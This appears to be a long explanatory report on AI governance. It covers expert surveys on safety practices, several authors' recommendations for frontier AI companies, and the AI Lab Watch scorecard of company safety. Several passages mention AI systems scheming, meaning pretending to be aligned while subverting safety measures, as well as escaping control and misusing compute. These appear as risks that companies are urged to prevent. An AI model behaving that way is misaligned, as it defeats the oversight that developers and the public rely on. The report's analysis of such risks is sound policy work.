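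People from the private sector were less supportive than others of using compute to identify systems for scrutiny, with an average of −0.17 compared with 0.79. They were also less supportive of companies notifying an independent public body after crossing a capability threshold (0.50 compared with 1.33). These comparisons probably involve only about 12 people from the private sector and 33 others, because all the averages that Schuett and colleagues report in this analysis are multiples of 1/12 for the first group and 1/33 for the second.

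The survey also didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea. Some participants questioned this in the comment boxes, and the paper says that the questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

### Developers' responsibility and the effect of mitigations

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, participants saw the spread of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could then change their own answers. The study began with 272 experts in September 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds by November. Unlike the respondents to the 2024 effectiveness survey, participants estimated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

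The experts placed the most responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similarly high ratings. The study's definition of responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm, so a high rating does not show which of these the experts had in mind. The ratings also do not show what a developer should do.

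The experts also estimated the chance, by late 2030, of a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. They considered two scenarios, one in which companies and governments carried on as they were and one in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. With these efforts, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for the risks created by competition between developers. The estimate did not fall below 5% for any risk.

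A developer cannot use these figures to choose between practices. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the package of efforts vague, so one expert may have imagined better testing while another imagined new laws. They also assumed in the scenario that the efforts were cost-effective, and did not ask who would pay.

### How far the surveys are comparable

The four surveys differ in who answered as well as in what they asked.

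| Survey | Respondents | Industry presence | Main question | Organisations behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 51 of 92 invited | 49% from AGI labs | Should labs do this? | GovAI |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | 76 of 303 invited | 7.9% from industry | Would this reduce a given risk? | Future of Life Institute, KU Leuven, GovAI, Stanford |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2025 | 166 of 379 invited | 21.6% from the private sector | How should thresholds work? | GovAI, OECD.AI, Oxford |
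| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | 272, partly self-nominated | Included, share not comparable | How severe are the risks, and who is responsible? | MIT, University of Queensland |

Support for third-party audits fell from 98% in 2023 to between 62% and 87% in 2024, depending on the risk. The 2024 survey's more specific question may explain much of the fall, but its sample also had far fewer people from AI companies and many more specialists from other fields.

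The surveys are not fully independent of one another. Jonas Schuett led the 2023 survey and the one on thresholds, and Noemi Dreksler worked on the 2023 survey and the one on effectiveness. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but according to the paper it did not influence the data collection, analysis or reporting.

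Newer evidence on developers' practices comes mainly from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute included a company questionnaire in its 2026 index, with 16 questions on whistleblowing, six on external testing before deployment and three on internal deployment. The answers can help establish what companies do, but not whether experts think those practices work. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues were still calling for a Delphi study of which mitigations are effective and practical.

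### Support for pausing under different wordings

The thresholds survey is a better test of whether experts still agree when questions are more specific, because it put several versions of one idea to largely the same people. The 2023 survey's single statement on pausing averaged 1.6. In 2024, respondents gave an average of 1.27 to pausing development and deployment when a model crosses a red line, and 0.83 to pausing when a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The broader statement that capability thresholds should help determine whether to pause development averaged 0.50 and was among the most divisive in the survey.

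Support was highest for statements that assumed the difficult judgment had already been made. A red line is unacceptable by definition, and the 2023 phrase "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" let each respondent imagine a case that deserved a pause. A capability threshold requires someone to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and the same experts agreed that it remains unclear what safeguards would be adequate (1.13).

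Experts' support for outside checks therefore holds up much better than their support for any particular trigger when the questions are more specific. The surveys offer little support to a company that refuses all independent scrutiny, but a company that disputes exactly when it should stop training a model can point to disagreement among the experts. None of the surveys covered how long a delay, or how large a loss to competitors, would be worth accepting.

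## How individual authors decide what AI companies should do

Companies can't do everything that might reduce risk, so anyone writing a list of recommendations has to judge how much delay or lost business a safety measure is worth.

Holden Karnofsky, Zach Stein-Perlman and Sam Bowman each published a list of actions for AI companies in 2023 or 2024, and they reasoned in much the same way. Each assumed a way AI could cause a catastrophe, a date by which it might be powerful enough to do so, and a kind of company that would take the advice. Each then chose actions that seemed likely to prevent that catastrophe with acceptable downsides.

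In an October 2024 post on AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman advised companies to begin their security work with datacentre construction, so that they can switch to extreme security quickly when they need it. He worries that someone will steal a model that can greatly speed up AI research and use it to build even more powerful AI. He thought such models could plausibly appear as early as 2027. Once they exist, AI could help with much of the security work but couldn't do much to speed up construction. Someone who expected such models in 2040 could accept the rest of his argument and still see no reason to start building in 2024.

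### Karnofsky on preparing to give up profit

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* on the blog Cold Takes in early 2023. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, would arrive within ten years. He feared a race between cautious developers and incautious rivals, who would deploy dangerous systems for their own gain or steal them from the cautious developers.

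In that race, a careful company may at some point have to refuse a large profit, and much of Karnofsky's list is meant to ensure that it can. An ordinary corporation has legal duties to its shareholders, and he warned that they could sue it for giving up profits by holding back a model that might cause a global catastrophe. A company can reduce this problem by registering as a public benefit corporation, which gives its leaders more freedom to consider the public, or by putting a nonprofit in control. It also needs board members who can make hard decisions well, and employees and investors who know in advance that their shares might lose value.

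Karnofsky also wanted companies to rehearse these decisions. He suggested questions such as:

- When would the company stop training more powerful models?
- Whom would it tell if it thought it was building something very dangerous, and when would it approach the government?
- When would extremely costly security be worth the money?
- What would it do with AI that could do most of what humans can?

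Companies already face smaller versions of these decisions, such as whether to publish a research breakthrough, and can practice on them. He also advised companies to go further on security than commercial incentives would justify, and to hire people to experiment with unusual protections that might take years to develop.

His advice on what to avoid is more contentious. His best guess was that flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers would attract money and incautious competitors, leaving less time to prepare. He doubted that releasing models openly would help with the risks he cared about most, or that blocking pornography and misleading images was a key way to reduce them. He also thought companies generally shouldn't try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. When a company said a decision was for humanity's benefit, he often asked himself whether a purely commercial motive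 could also justify it.

Karnofsky said he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each thing he discussed, but he chose not to. Focusing on measures that companies had already tried makes his list realistic, but it leaves little room for untried ones, and readers can't check his claim without the companies' names.

He disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and owned equity in both. His family therefore had a financial interest in his conclusion that careful companies also need to succeed commercially. Other parts of his advice, such as publishing fewer impressive results, could have cost both companies money. The disclosure is a good reason to look for independent support for the advice that serves that interest, but not to dismiss the whole list.

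### Stein-Perlman's ten areas

Stein-Perlman wrote for a responsible company acting alone, and his list is closer to a set of instructions. It has ten main areas.

| Area | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Security | Be ready to adopt extreme security before theft of its models would be disastrous |
| Control | Stop models in internal use from subverting safety measures or escaping |
| Misuse | Test models before release and keep dangerous abilities away from users |
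| Accountability | Show risk assessments and release plans to outside auditors, who publish their own summaries |
| Plan for AGI | Work out what to do once AI can make top human scientists obsolete |
| Safety research | Share it, and give outside researchers deeper access to released models |
| Policy | Tell policymakers what AI can do, and don't obstruct good policy |
| Staff | Let employees discuss AI risks publicly, apart from confidential details |
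| Public statements | Describe a plausible worst case and say how likely it is |
| If-then planning | Set precautions in advance for particular warning signs |

If-then planning is meant to appeal to people who disagree about the risks. Someone who expects no warning signs should expect never to have to take the promised precautions. But Stein-Perlman doesn't rely on it for security, because a company that waited for a warning sign would not have time to rebuild its datacentres. It would then have to continue unsafely or pause while less scrupulous companies raced ahead.

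He claimed that the actions were worthwhile, but said in a footnote that he was not confident this was true of preventing misuse or of accountability for risk assessment. He thought misuse had "positive second-order effects", perhaps meaning that small incidents would alert people to larger dangers. He also thought accountability might achieve little if only one company adopted it, although the experts strongly supported third-party audits.

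Stein-Perlman called the post incomplete. He wrote that a good version would explain the problem behind each action, answer obvious objections, and say what the downsides are and which are worth accepting. He also admitted that some items amount to doing good things in an area without specifying what. The missing downsides are the most serious gap, because he includes actions on the grounds that their safety benefit outweighs the loss in competitiveness, but for most of them he describes neither.

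### Bowman's three stages

Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) for Anthropic or a developer in a similar position. He stressed that it was his own view and not a company commitment. He defined transformative AI as AI that could replace a human in any job people can do remotely, including AI research. He assumed that such AI, if possible, would probably arrive this decade, in a world not wildly different from today's, and that it could lead to far more capable systems within months or years.

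Bowman divided the work into three stages according to what the company's best models can do.

Bowman listed 19 goals for the first stage, before transformative AI. These include making early transformative AI reliably harmless, protecting model weights, preparing to pause, and beginning work on the possible welfare of AI systems. He said the company should also prepare safety cases, reports giving evidence that a system is safe under particular circumstances. Its board would have the final say on these, but he wanted widely respected outside organisations to judge them too. He called the lack of such organisations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't address directly.

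The second stage, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves, has six goals. The hardest is to solve the core problems of alignment, or a closely related problem, "fully, perfectly" before AI becomes substantially superhuman. Alignment here means ensuring that developers can confidently steer what their systems do.

The third stage has no goals. If all has gone well, the company has already made its most important decisions, and governments are heavily involved. Any major decisions the company still faces should go to institutions with the wisdom and democratic legitimacy to make them.

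Bowman's best idea for other companies is the LeCun Test, which checks how well a safety framework is written. It is presumably named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist well known for doubting these risks. If a rival adopted an exact copy of a good framework and put someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI safety are mostly nonsense, the framework should still make the rival behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious. Most of Stein-Perlman's list would fail this test, since a sceptic could decide that almost anything counted as "great risk assessment", but he wrote it for a company that already wanted to do the right thing.

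Bowman's first goal is easier to question. He called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in the first stage, subject to safety constraints, because his team needs access to advanced models for its research. A company that cared only about profit would have the same priority, so Karnofsky's question about commercial motives applies here. Bowman's reason may still be good, but an outside reader should want more evidence for this goal than for one that costs Anthropic money.

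### How assumptions produce a plan for AGI

Karnofsky asked what a company would do with AI that could match most human abilities, but did not choose an answer. Stein-Perlman chose one, and it shows how much a recommendation can depend on assumptions.

He proposed that the company build AI systems that can replace human researchers and are trustworthy enough for people to defer to, including on what to do about AI as a whole. He suggested allowing five to ten years after AGI for this, and said nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until it is done. To get that time, the company would inform the US government and persuade it to temporarily stop anyone from building superintelligence. The company's AGI could help by making it easier for other countries to accept such limits and for the United States to enforce them.

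Stein-Perlman credited most of this plan to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, while noting that Greenblatt did not necessarily endorse his version. It depends on at least five assumptions:

1. Superintelligence becomes possible soon after AGI.
2. Making AI safe enough takes years longer.
3. Someone will build superintelligence unsafely unless somebody stops them.
4. The US government can stop them, and a company can persuade it to.
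5. Nobody steals the AGI, and it doesn't escape.

Without either of the first two assumptions, the company has much less need to buy time. It could solve the safety problems first and then hand the big decisions to a democratic process. Stein-Perlman considered and rejected this plan because he expected safety research to take too long. Bowman had proposed a similar plan a month earlier, so he and Stein-Perlman disagree about the end of the process largely because they disagree about how fast safety research can go. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog supports Stein-Perlman on this point, describing an adequate understanding of whether models are aligned as unlikely to arrive in time.

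Dropping the third assumption would make the government unnecessary, at least for buying time. A company with no reckless competitors could simply wait.

The fourth assumption is probably the most doubtful, because it depends on people outside the company. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out plans for different levels of political support. In Plan A, there is strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited computing power and little support.

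The shortest period Stein-Perlman suggested was five years. Nine months is 15% of that, and even the best case of Plan B is two years short. A company without government help would therefore need to choose safety work it could finish in months, and might have to rely on AI systems it had barely checked.

A company in the position of Plan C would also have to decide when to use its lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that the company should probably accept some extra risk of losing control early on, to save time for the later work of making it safe to hand research over to AI. A company with a large lead could pause sooner, but the roadmap describes such a lead as unlikely.

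The last assumption connects the AGI plan to the rest of Stein-Perlman's list, because the plan may fail before it begins if the company's security is poor. A government ban on building superintelligence would be much harder to enforce if criminals or a foreign state already had a copy of the AGI.

### Whether a responsible company needs to be transparent

Stein-Perlman wrote that companies that aren't responsible should face demands for transparency instead. This led to a dispute in the comments when he posted the AI Lab Watch list on the forum LessWrong.

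The commenter Orpheus16 suggested companies should also publish forecasts of what their models will be able to do, discuss their views of the risks in public, and push for stronger reporting rules. Stein-Perlman mostly agreed, but said transparency mattered more for companies he trusted less. He argued that a company that knows it is reliable doesn't need transparency from its own perspective, and that some forms are burdensome, so he thought people should be more sympathetic when a company that seems responsible decides against more transparency.

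Orpheus16 replied that no existing company had earned that much trust. Many forms of transparency, such as telling the government about dangerous capabilities or letting officials interview staff, also seemed to place little burden on companies. If one responsible company showed that a measure worked, the government could more easily require it of the others. Orpheus16 thought one of the most notable downsides for a company was that officials might regulate the industry once they understood the danger.

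Greenblatt thought the drawbacks were more varied than that. Informing one part of the government would take little staff time, but officials might respond by merging the companies into a national project to develop AI faster. Strong whistleblower protections could lead to leaked secrets, while purely internal ones have "basically no teeth" against the company as a whole. Public discussion of risks could damage a company's reputation, and independent inspectors might later disagree with it about safety. He was not arguing against all unilateral transparency, and Orpheus16 became less sure about what the main drawback was.

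A serious weakness in Stein-Perlman's argument is that a company can wrongly believe it is responsible, and it would then conclude, as a responsible company would, that it could skip transparency. Outsiders can't tell the two apart without the information that transparency would provide. His AGI plan also depends on the US government believing a company's warnings, which would be easier if the company had been open with officials for years.

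Orpheus16 therefore has the better case on measures with few downsides, such as giving the government the results of dangerous capability evaluations. The downsides Greenblatt lists are a good reason to consider more burdensome measures separately, especially whistleblowing to outsiders. Stein-Perlman declined to recommend that with confidence, although experts in the 2024 survey rated whistleblower protections highly.

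Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that companies publish risk reports, which review the evidence about each company's current and near-future catastrophic risk. It warns that publishing only safety cases, which argue for the one conclusion that a system is safe, would worsen people's understanding of the risks. A risk report would be more useful to an outsider who doesn't already trust the company.

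### Lists from 2025 and 2026

Later authors with similar worries gave very different advice. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), Joshua Clymer wrote a plan for Magma, an imaginary responsible developer whose only goal is to prevent AI or a small group of humans from taking over. He assumed that Magma was within a few months of the frontier, that AI could automate AI research within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year.

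Clymer advised Magma to improve its models about as fast as possible at first, giving up no more than around 5% of its speed for safety. Karnofsky had advised almost the opposite. Both took seriously the chance that advanced AI would arrive early, so the expected date doesn't explain the difference. Karnofsky saw an early arrival as a reason to buy time, while Clymer saw it as a reason to gain influence and better AI assistance in time to use them.

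Karnofsky and Clymer disagreed more about how one company affects the rest. Karnofsky thought each impressive result would help attract reckless competitors, and that public excitement about AI might still fade. Clymer, writing two years later, thought competitors would keep going whatever Magma did. He also thought early models were probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe, so racing ahead with them would do little harm.

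Clymer's plan changes once AI makes AI software research about three times faster. After that, he thought slowing down at some point would probably be wise, and he preferred a coordinated pause if one was possible. If Magma was falling far behind, it might stop competing and put all its resources into safety and advocacy. He admitted that the threefold figure was "fairly arbitrary". An arbitrary threshold is a problem in practice because a company that profits from going fast has a reason to keep concluding that it hasn't reached it.

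Another approach is to recommend only what a varied group can accept. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. The paper's 13 authors include researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and Tsinghua University. The paper defines two thresholds and recommends two measures for each.

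| By the time that | A frontier developer should |
|---|---|
| Going without AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers | Understand how its models are trained, tested and made safe; be able to detect AI agents seriously misusing its computing power |
| AI agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help | Promptly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research; prevent people or AI systems from stealing its critical software |

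The workshop's advice refers to the "home government", whereas in Stein-Perlman's plan the company informs the US government, so a Chinese developer could follow the workshop's advice as written. The trade-off for this wider appeal is that the list covers much less, with nothing on what to do after AGI or when to pause. Clymer and colleagues described the thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action, and thought most safety practices would take more than two years to prepare.

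By 2026, Anthropic's safety framework separated what the company would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the development of this new version, which begins with the industry recommendations. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July keeps that section and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

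According to GovAI, Anthropic reasoned that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Clymer's threefold threshold could create the same incentive.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. One commenter on Karnofsky's post about the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, questioned whether Karnofsky's views had been consistent, citing his earlier report in favour of if-then commitments.

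Karnofsky's 2023 list partly supports both sides. He had already written that such commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail. But he also thought that making a commitment would make a company more likely to do the right thing when doing otherwise was more profitable. A commitment offers much less of that protection if the company can withdraw it whenever its rivals don't match it.

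## How AI Lab Watch scored companies

Zach Stein-Perlman began grading companies about six months before he published his list of what they should do. His scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave each company a percentage in several categories and one overall, but none of these percentages measures how safe a company is. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic stays in first place under most changes to the weights, though some smaller gaps between companies do not persist.

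### From actions to percentages

Stein-Perlman produced the scores in four steps:

1. He collected actions that would make a frontier company safer and turned them into criteria.
2. He grouped the criteria into categories, such as risk assessment.
3. He gave every criterion and every category a weight.
4. He looked for public evidence of what each company was doing and decided how much credit it deserved.

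On the AI Lab Watch homepage, Stein-Perlman explained that the weights reflect how important something currently is for safety and how much signal the criteria capture, meaning roughly how much the evidence reveals about a company's real conduct. An important practice can therefore have a low weight because outsiders can't observe it well. This is a sensible way to rank companies, but it makes the weights hard to dispute. For example, planning has a weight of 6%, and a reader can't tell whether he thought planning mattered little or that published plans reveal little.

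Deciding how much credit to give also took judgement. One criterion in the 2024 version was whether a company let third parties test its models for dangerous capabilities. A commenter pointed to a news report that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to a model before release. Stein-Perlman replied that DeepMind seemed to have shared only a version with its safety training and filters in place, so it didn't deserve too much credit. Testers who can't remove the safeguards learn less about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

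### The 2024 and 2025 versions

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch as a beta in April 2024. Its categories included deployment, training, security, risk assessment, internal governance and alignment research. OpenAI and Anthropic were the least bad companies by its scores. When a reader asked for a way to change the scoring weights, Stein-Perlman put the scores into a spreadsheet that anyone could copy. Some overall scores were one point higher in the spreadsheet than on the website, probably because the website rounded down.

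He also published reference pages that did not affect the scores. Between May and July 2024, he used his blog, also called *AI Lab Watch*, to announce pages on companies' commitments, integrity and policy advocacy.

The May 2025 rebuild had seven categories and seven companies, and readers could click on any score to see the details behind it. These were the scores on 13 July 2025, in percent:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
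|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
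| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall** | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

An AI system is scheming when it pretends to be aligned and subverts safety measures to gain power. "Boosting safety research" covers researching extreme risks, publishing that research so other companies can use it, and helping outside researchers through mentoring and deep access to models.

To get a company's overall score, multiply each category score by its weight and add the results. For Anthropic, in the order of the table:

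11.9 + 0.6 + 9.5 + 1.4 + 0.4 + 2.8 + 0.8 = 27.4

Risk assessment and safety research contributed 21.4 of those points. They also supplied about three-quarters of DeepMind's total and nearly four-fifths of OpenAI's, although the two categories account for only 41% of the weight. The leading companies were therefore ahead mostly because they tested their models and published research. None of them scored more than 12% on preventing scheming, preventing misuse or preparing for extreme security, which together account for 45% of the weight.

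Anthropic scored 68% for safety research but only 3% for security. The security score measured whether a company was preparing to protect its weights and code against top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. In a June 2025 post excerpted on Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page, Stein-Perlman wrote that companies' published policies included plans only for security levels 3 to 4, even for powerful AI. On this five-level scale from the think tank RAND, only level 5 is meant to stop the most capable attackers. Anthropic's 3% means that Stein-Perlman found almost no public sign that the company was preparing for that level of protection, not that anyone could easily steal its models in 2025.

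Maintenance of AI Lab Watch seems to have stopped in September 2025, the date of the last newsletter that Reletter lists. The July scores were out of date by then because xAI had since published a safety framework, which Stein-Perlman called "dreadful". The Future of Life Institute later reused his tracking of companies' safety research in its index.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, are scored on how well they test their models and how well they secure them. Alder is good at testing and bad at security, while Birch is mediocre at both.

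| Invented example | Testing | Security | Total if testing has 60% of the weight | Total if testing has 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| Birch | 40 | 50 | 44 | 47 |

Alder wins by 12 points with the first set of weights and loses by 9 with the second, although neither company's practices have changed. Alder leads whenever testing has more than about 43% of the weight.

In the 2025 scorecard, Meta and xAI had the same score in five of the seven categories. In the other two, Meta had 28% for safety research and 0% for sharing information on risks, while xAI had 0% and 28%. Meta ranked higher only because Stein-Perlman weighted safety research at 14% and information sharing at 8%.

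Anthropic's lead depends much less on the category weights. If all seven categories had equal weight, Anthropic would score about 26%, DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, so the order at the top would stay the same. DeepMind's largest advantage over Anthropic was in planning, but for DeepMind to draw level on that alone, planning's weight would have to rise from 6% to about 39% of the total, with the other weights shrinking in proportion. Critics of Anthropic's first place would do better to question the criteria or the evidence than the weights.

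### Hendrycks's objections

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave the most detailed criticism of the 2024 version. He commented on the launch on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Stein-Perlman thanked him for the long LessWrong comment and called such feedback very helpful, but said he disagreed on some facts. He offered to write a detailed defence if readers thought the comment showed that the project was full of mistakes.

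**Focus.** The website said it was about extreme risks, but Hendrycks thought it was mainly about AI systems escaping human control and should have said so. For example, its risk assessment criteria didn't seem to give biological threats as much priority as scheming AI. He also thought the scorecard handled its main concern badly. Many people who worry about AI escaping think it could well happen during training, so he would have put about half the priority on reducing risk at that stage.

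The complaint about disclosure no longer applies to the 2025 homepage, which describes Stein-Perlman as worried that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The weights kept the same emphasis, with 21% for scheming and 12% for misuse. That is defensible given his view of the risks, but his totals don't suit a reader who worries mostly about bioterrorism.

**Double counting.** In the training category, a company earned twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight as for red teaming. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Hendrycks objected that the company didn't have to use these methods on the large models it released, and that the same work would probably earn points in two other categories, both on alignment. If one fact earns points in three places, its real weight is the sum of all three, which is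 more than any single listed weight. The rebuild made this less likely by putting safety research into a single category.

Hendrycks also suspected that the alignment scores depended on who had written the research. According to the website, companies other than the leaders published basically no alignment research, but Meta had published dozens of papers that the company described as alignment. Hendrycks considered such papers general capabilities work, and he was arguing that the scorecard needed a clear rule for what counts. In 2025 Meta received 28% for safety research, its only category score above 2%.

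Hendrycks thought the scorecard gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. This is a strong objection, but he didn't apply it consistently. He was surprised that Microsoft scored only 1% for risk assessment, because it had signed voluntary commitments at the White House and so, he reasoned, must be checking for dangers. He also wanted OpenAI to get credit for promising 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems.

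Stein-Perlman answered that the promise was smaller than it sounded. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If its computing power tripled every year, that amount would be about 0.25% of what it had by July 2027. Hendrycks replied that OpenAI employees outside the team had complained that the team had too much computing power, which is better evidence than the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team that month, and another commenter asked whether OpenAI's alignment score should fall to zero.

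**Security.** Hendrycks thought the security scores might be backwards, because Google and Microsoft had spent years protecting cloud services while Anthropic and OpenAI were startups. He said Google staff used physical security keys to log in, and other companies didn't reliably do even that. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Google's security was better, but said he couldn't capture its quality with objective criteria and public information. He asked for suggestions, but Hendrycks had no checklist to offer.

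This was probably Stein-Perlman's most important concession, because it means he published scores that conflicted with his own beliefs. Relying on public evidence tends to favour companies that write about their security over companies that are good at it. The 2025 category avoids part of this problem because it is about preparing for extreme attacks, and DeepMind is slightly ahead of Anthropic in it. Microsoft's zero is still very weak evidence of how hard its systems are to break into.

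Hendrycks read the scorecard as giving about half of its internal governance points for whistleblower policies and for not using non-disparagement agreements, which stop former staff from criticising a company. He asked why it gave no points for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. He also thought that large, old companies deserved more credit for processes that stop a chief executive from acting alone. GovAI's respondents had supported similar practices. None of the seven categories in the rebuilt 2025 version is about internal governance.

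Hendrycks also wanted to score companies on how they behave towards legislation, which he thought separated good companies from bad ones better than most of the criteria. His organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and had found some companies much more hostile than others. Stein-Perlman asked which ones, and offered to link to a good account of companies' lobbying and perhaps defer to it. He eventually wrote one himself in his last post, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), which reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic was neutral on the final version. It also reports that Anthropic supported SB 53, the weaker law that followed, and that OpenAI opposed it.

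AI Lab Watch never made lobbying a scoring category. Doing so would probably have increased Anthropic's lead, although Stein-Perlman thought every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree.

### Safeguards that a company may not need yet

Another commenter, who had given feedback before the launch, thought the deployment category contained a bug. Its first criterion let a company publish its model weights if the company had said what risk assessment result would make it stop. But other criteria in the category required safeguards, such as checking customers' identities, that a company can't enforce on people who have their own copy of the model. A company with an excellent policy for deciding when open release was safe would therefore lose points if it released a model's weights under that policy.

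The same problem affects companies that keep their weights private. Identity checks cost money and annoy customers, and the commenter didn't think such measures were worth it for low-risk models like those of early 2024. He would have given points to a company with a credible plan to add the safeguards once its models became dangerous. He suspected any scorecard of this kind would require some measures arbitrarily.

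Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw, though he didn't think fixing it would change any company's score at the time. He suggested giving the points either for checking identities or for showing readiness to start checking them at a reasonable threshold. The commenter then noticed that his own proposal would let a company earn points just by saying it would do something. For security, he wanted a demonstration, such as a server that well-funded professional hackers had tried and failed to break into.

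This objection conflicts with Hendrycks's. Ignoring promises penalizes a company that is sensibly waiting, but giving credit for plans rewards companies that are good at writing them. Asking for demonstrated readiness is probably the best compromise, though demonstrations are expensive and companies rarely publish them. The 2025 version moved in this direction. For example, its misuse category covers whether companies are preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse once their models could enable it, and only for models offered through an API.

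Stein-Perlman raised an even harder case, in which a perfectly responsible company might release a risky model because it thought alarming the public was worth the danger. He suggested that perhaps this company should get full points, but he didn't try to write a criterion for it, and noted that covering every nuance makes a scorecard harder to understand.

### What a score of 37% means

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website had so many numbers when Stein-Perlman was unenthusiastic about those in the 2025 version. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. Another reader liked the breakdown of each company's position but called it silly to base a score on guesswork. He asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody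 in the thread answered.

Each score was the percentage of available points that a company earned, after weighting. In July 2025, for example, Stein-Perlman gave OpenAI 37% of the points for boosting safety research. The scores didn't measure what share of the necessary research a company had done or how much risk it had removed. Anthropic's overall score of 27% and Meta's 5% therefore didn't mean that Anthropic was five times as safe. Even a score of 100% would show only that a company had done everything on Stein-Perlman's list, which he said was not exhaustive.

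On the homepage, Stein-Perlman wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", because the weights and the scores on particular criteria were largely judgement calls. Readers can check his descriptions of what companies should do and his accounts of what they had done against the public record and correct them, which they can't do with a weight of 21%. Oliver Habryka, who did some of the website's design, defended the numbers as a guide to the words, because they show readers where companies differ most or where a score is unusually high or low, which is usually what is worth reading about.

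In *Akash's Shortform*, Akash praised people who openly criticise AI companies and named Stein-Perlman as an example. Stein-Perlman replied that he would prefer to call his work "evaluation". He argued that evaluation has to track the truth, and that it often helps to notice the good things companies do.

One commenter on the 2024 launch hoped readers would treat the scores as a measure of how responsible each company was relative to its competitors. Whether a company's conduct is good enough in absolute terms is a separate question, which includes whether it should be building such powerful AI at all. Even the company with the highest score could cause a catastrophe. Stein-Perlman never set a pass mark above which there was reason to think a company was acceptably safe, so the scores ranked companies without certifying any of them.

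In 2025, Anthropic had the best score for risk assessment and DeepMind had the best for planning. A company that matched the best score in every category would still have totaled only 29%, leaving most of Stein-Perlman's list undone.

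## How SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute calculate ratings

One man used his own judgement to set AI Lab Watch's criteria, weights and scores. Two organisations have tried to rely less on a single person's judgement. SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches AI risk management, wrote a long checklist and published the numbers behind its scores, so readers can check its arithmetic. Its scores cover only companies' published policies. The Future of Life Institute gives evidence to a panel of experts, who decide what matters most. Its grades cover much more of what companies do, but outsiders cannot recalculate them.

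### SaferAI's tree of criteria

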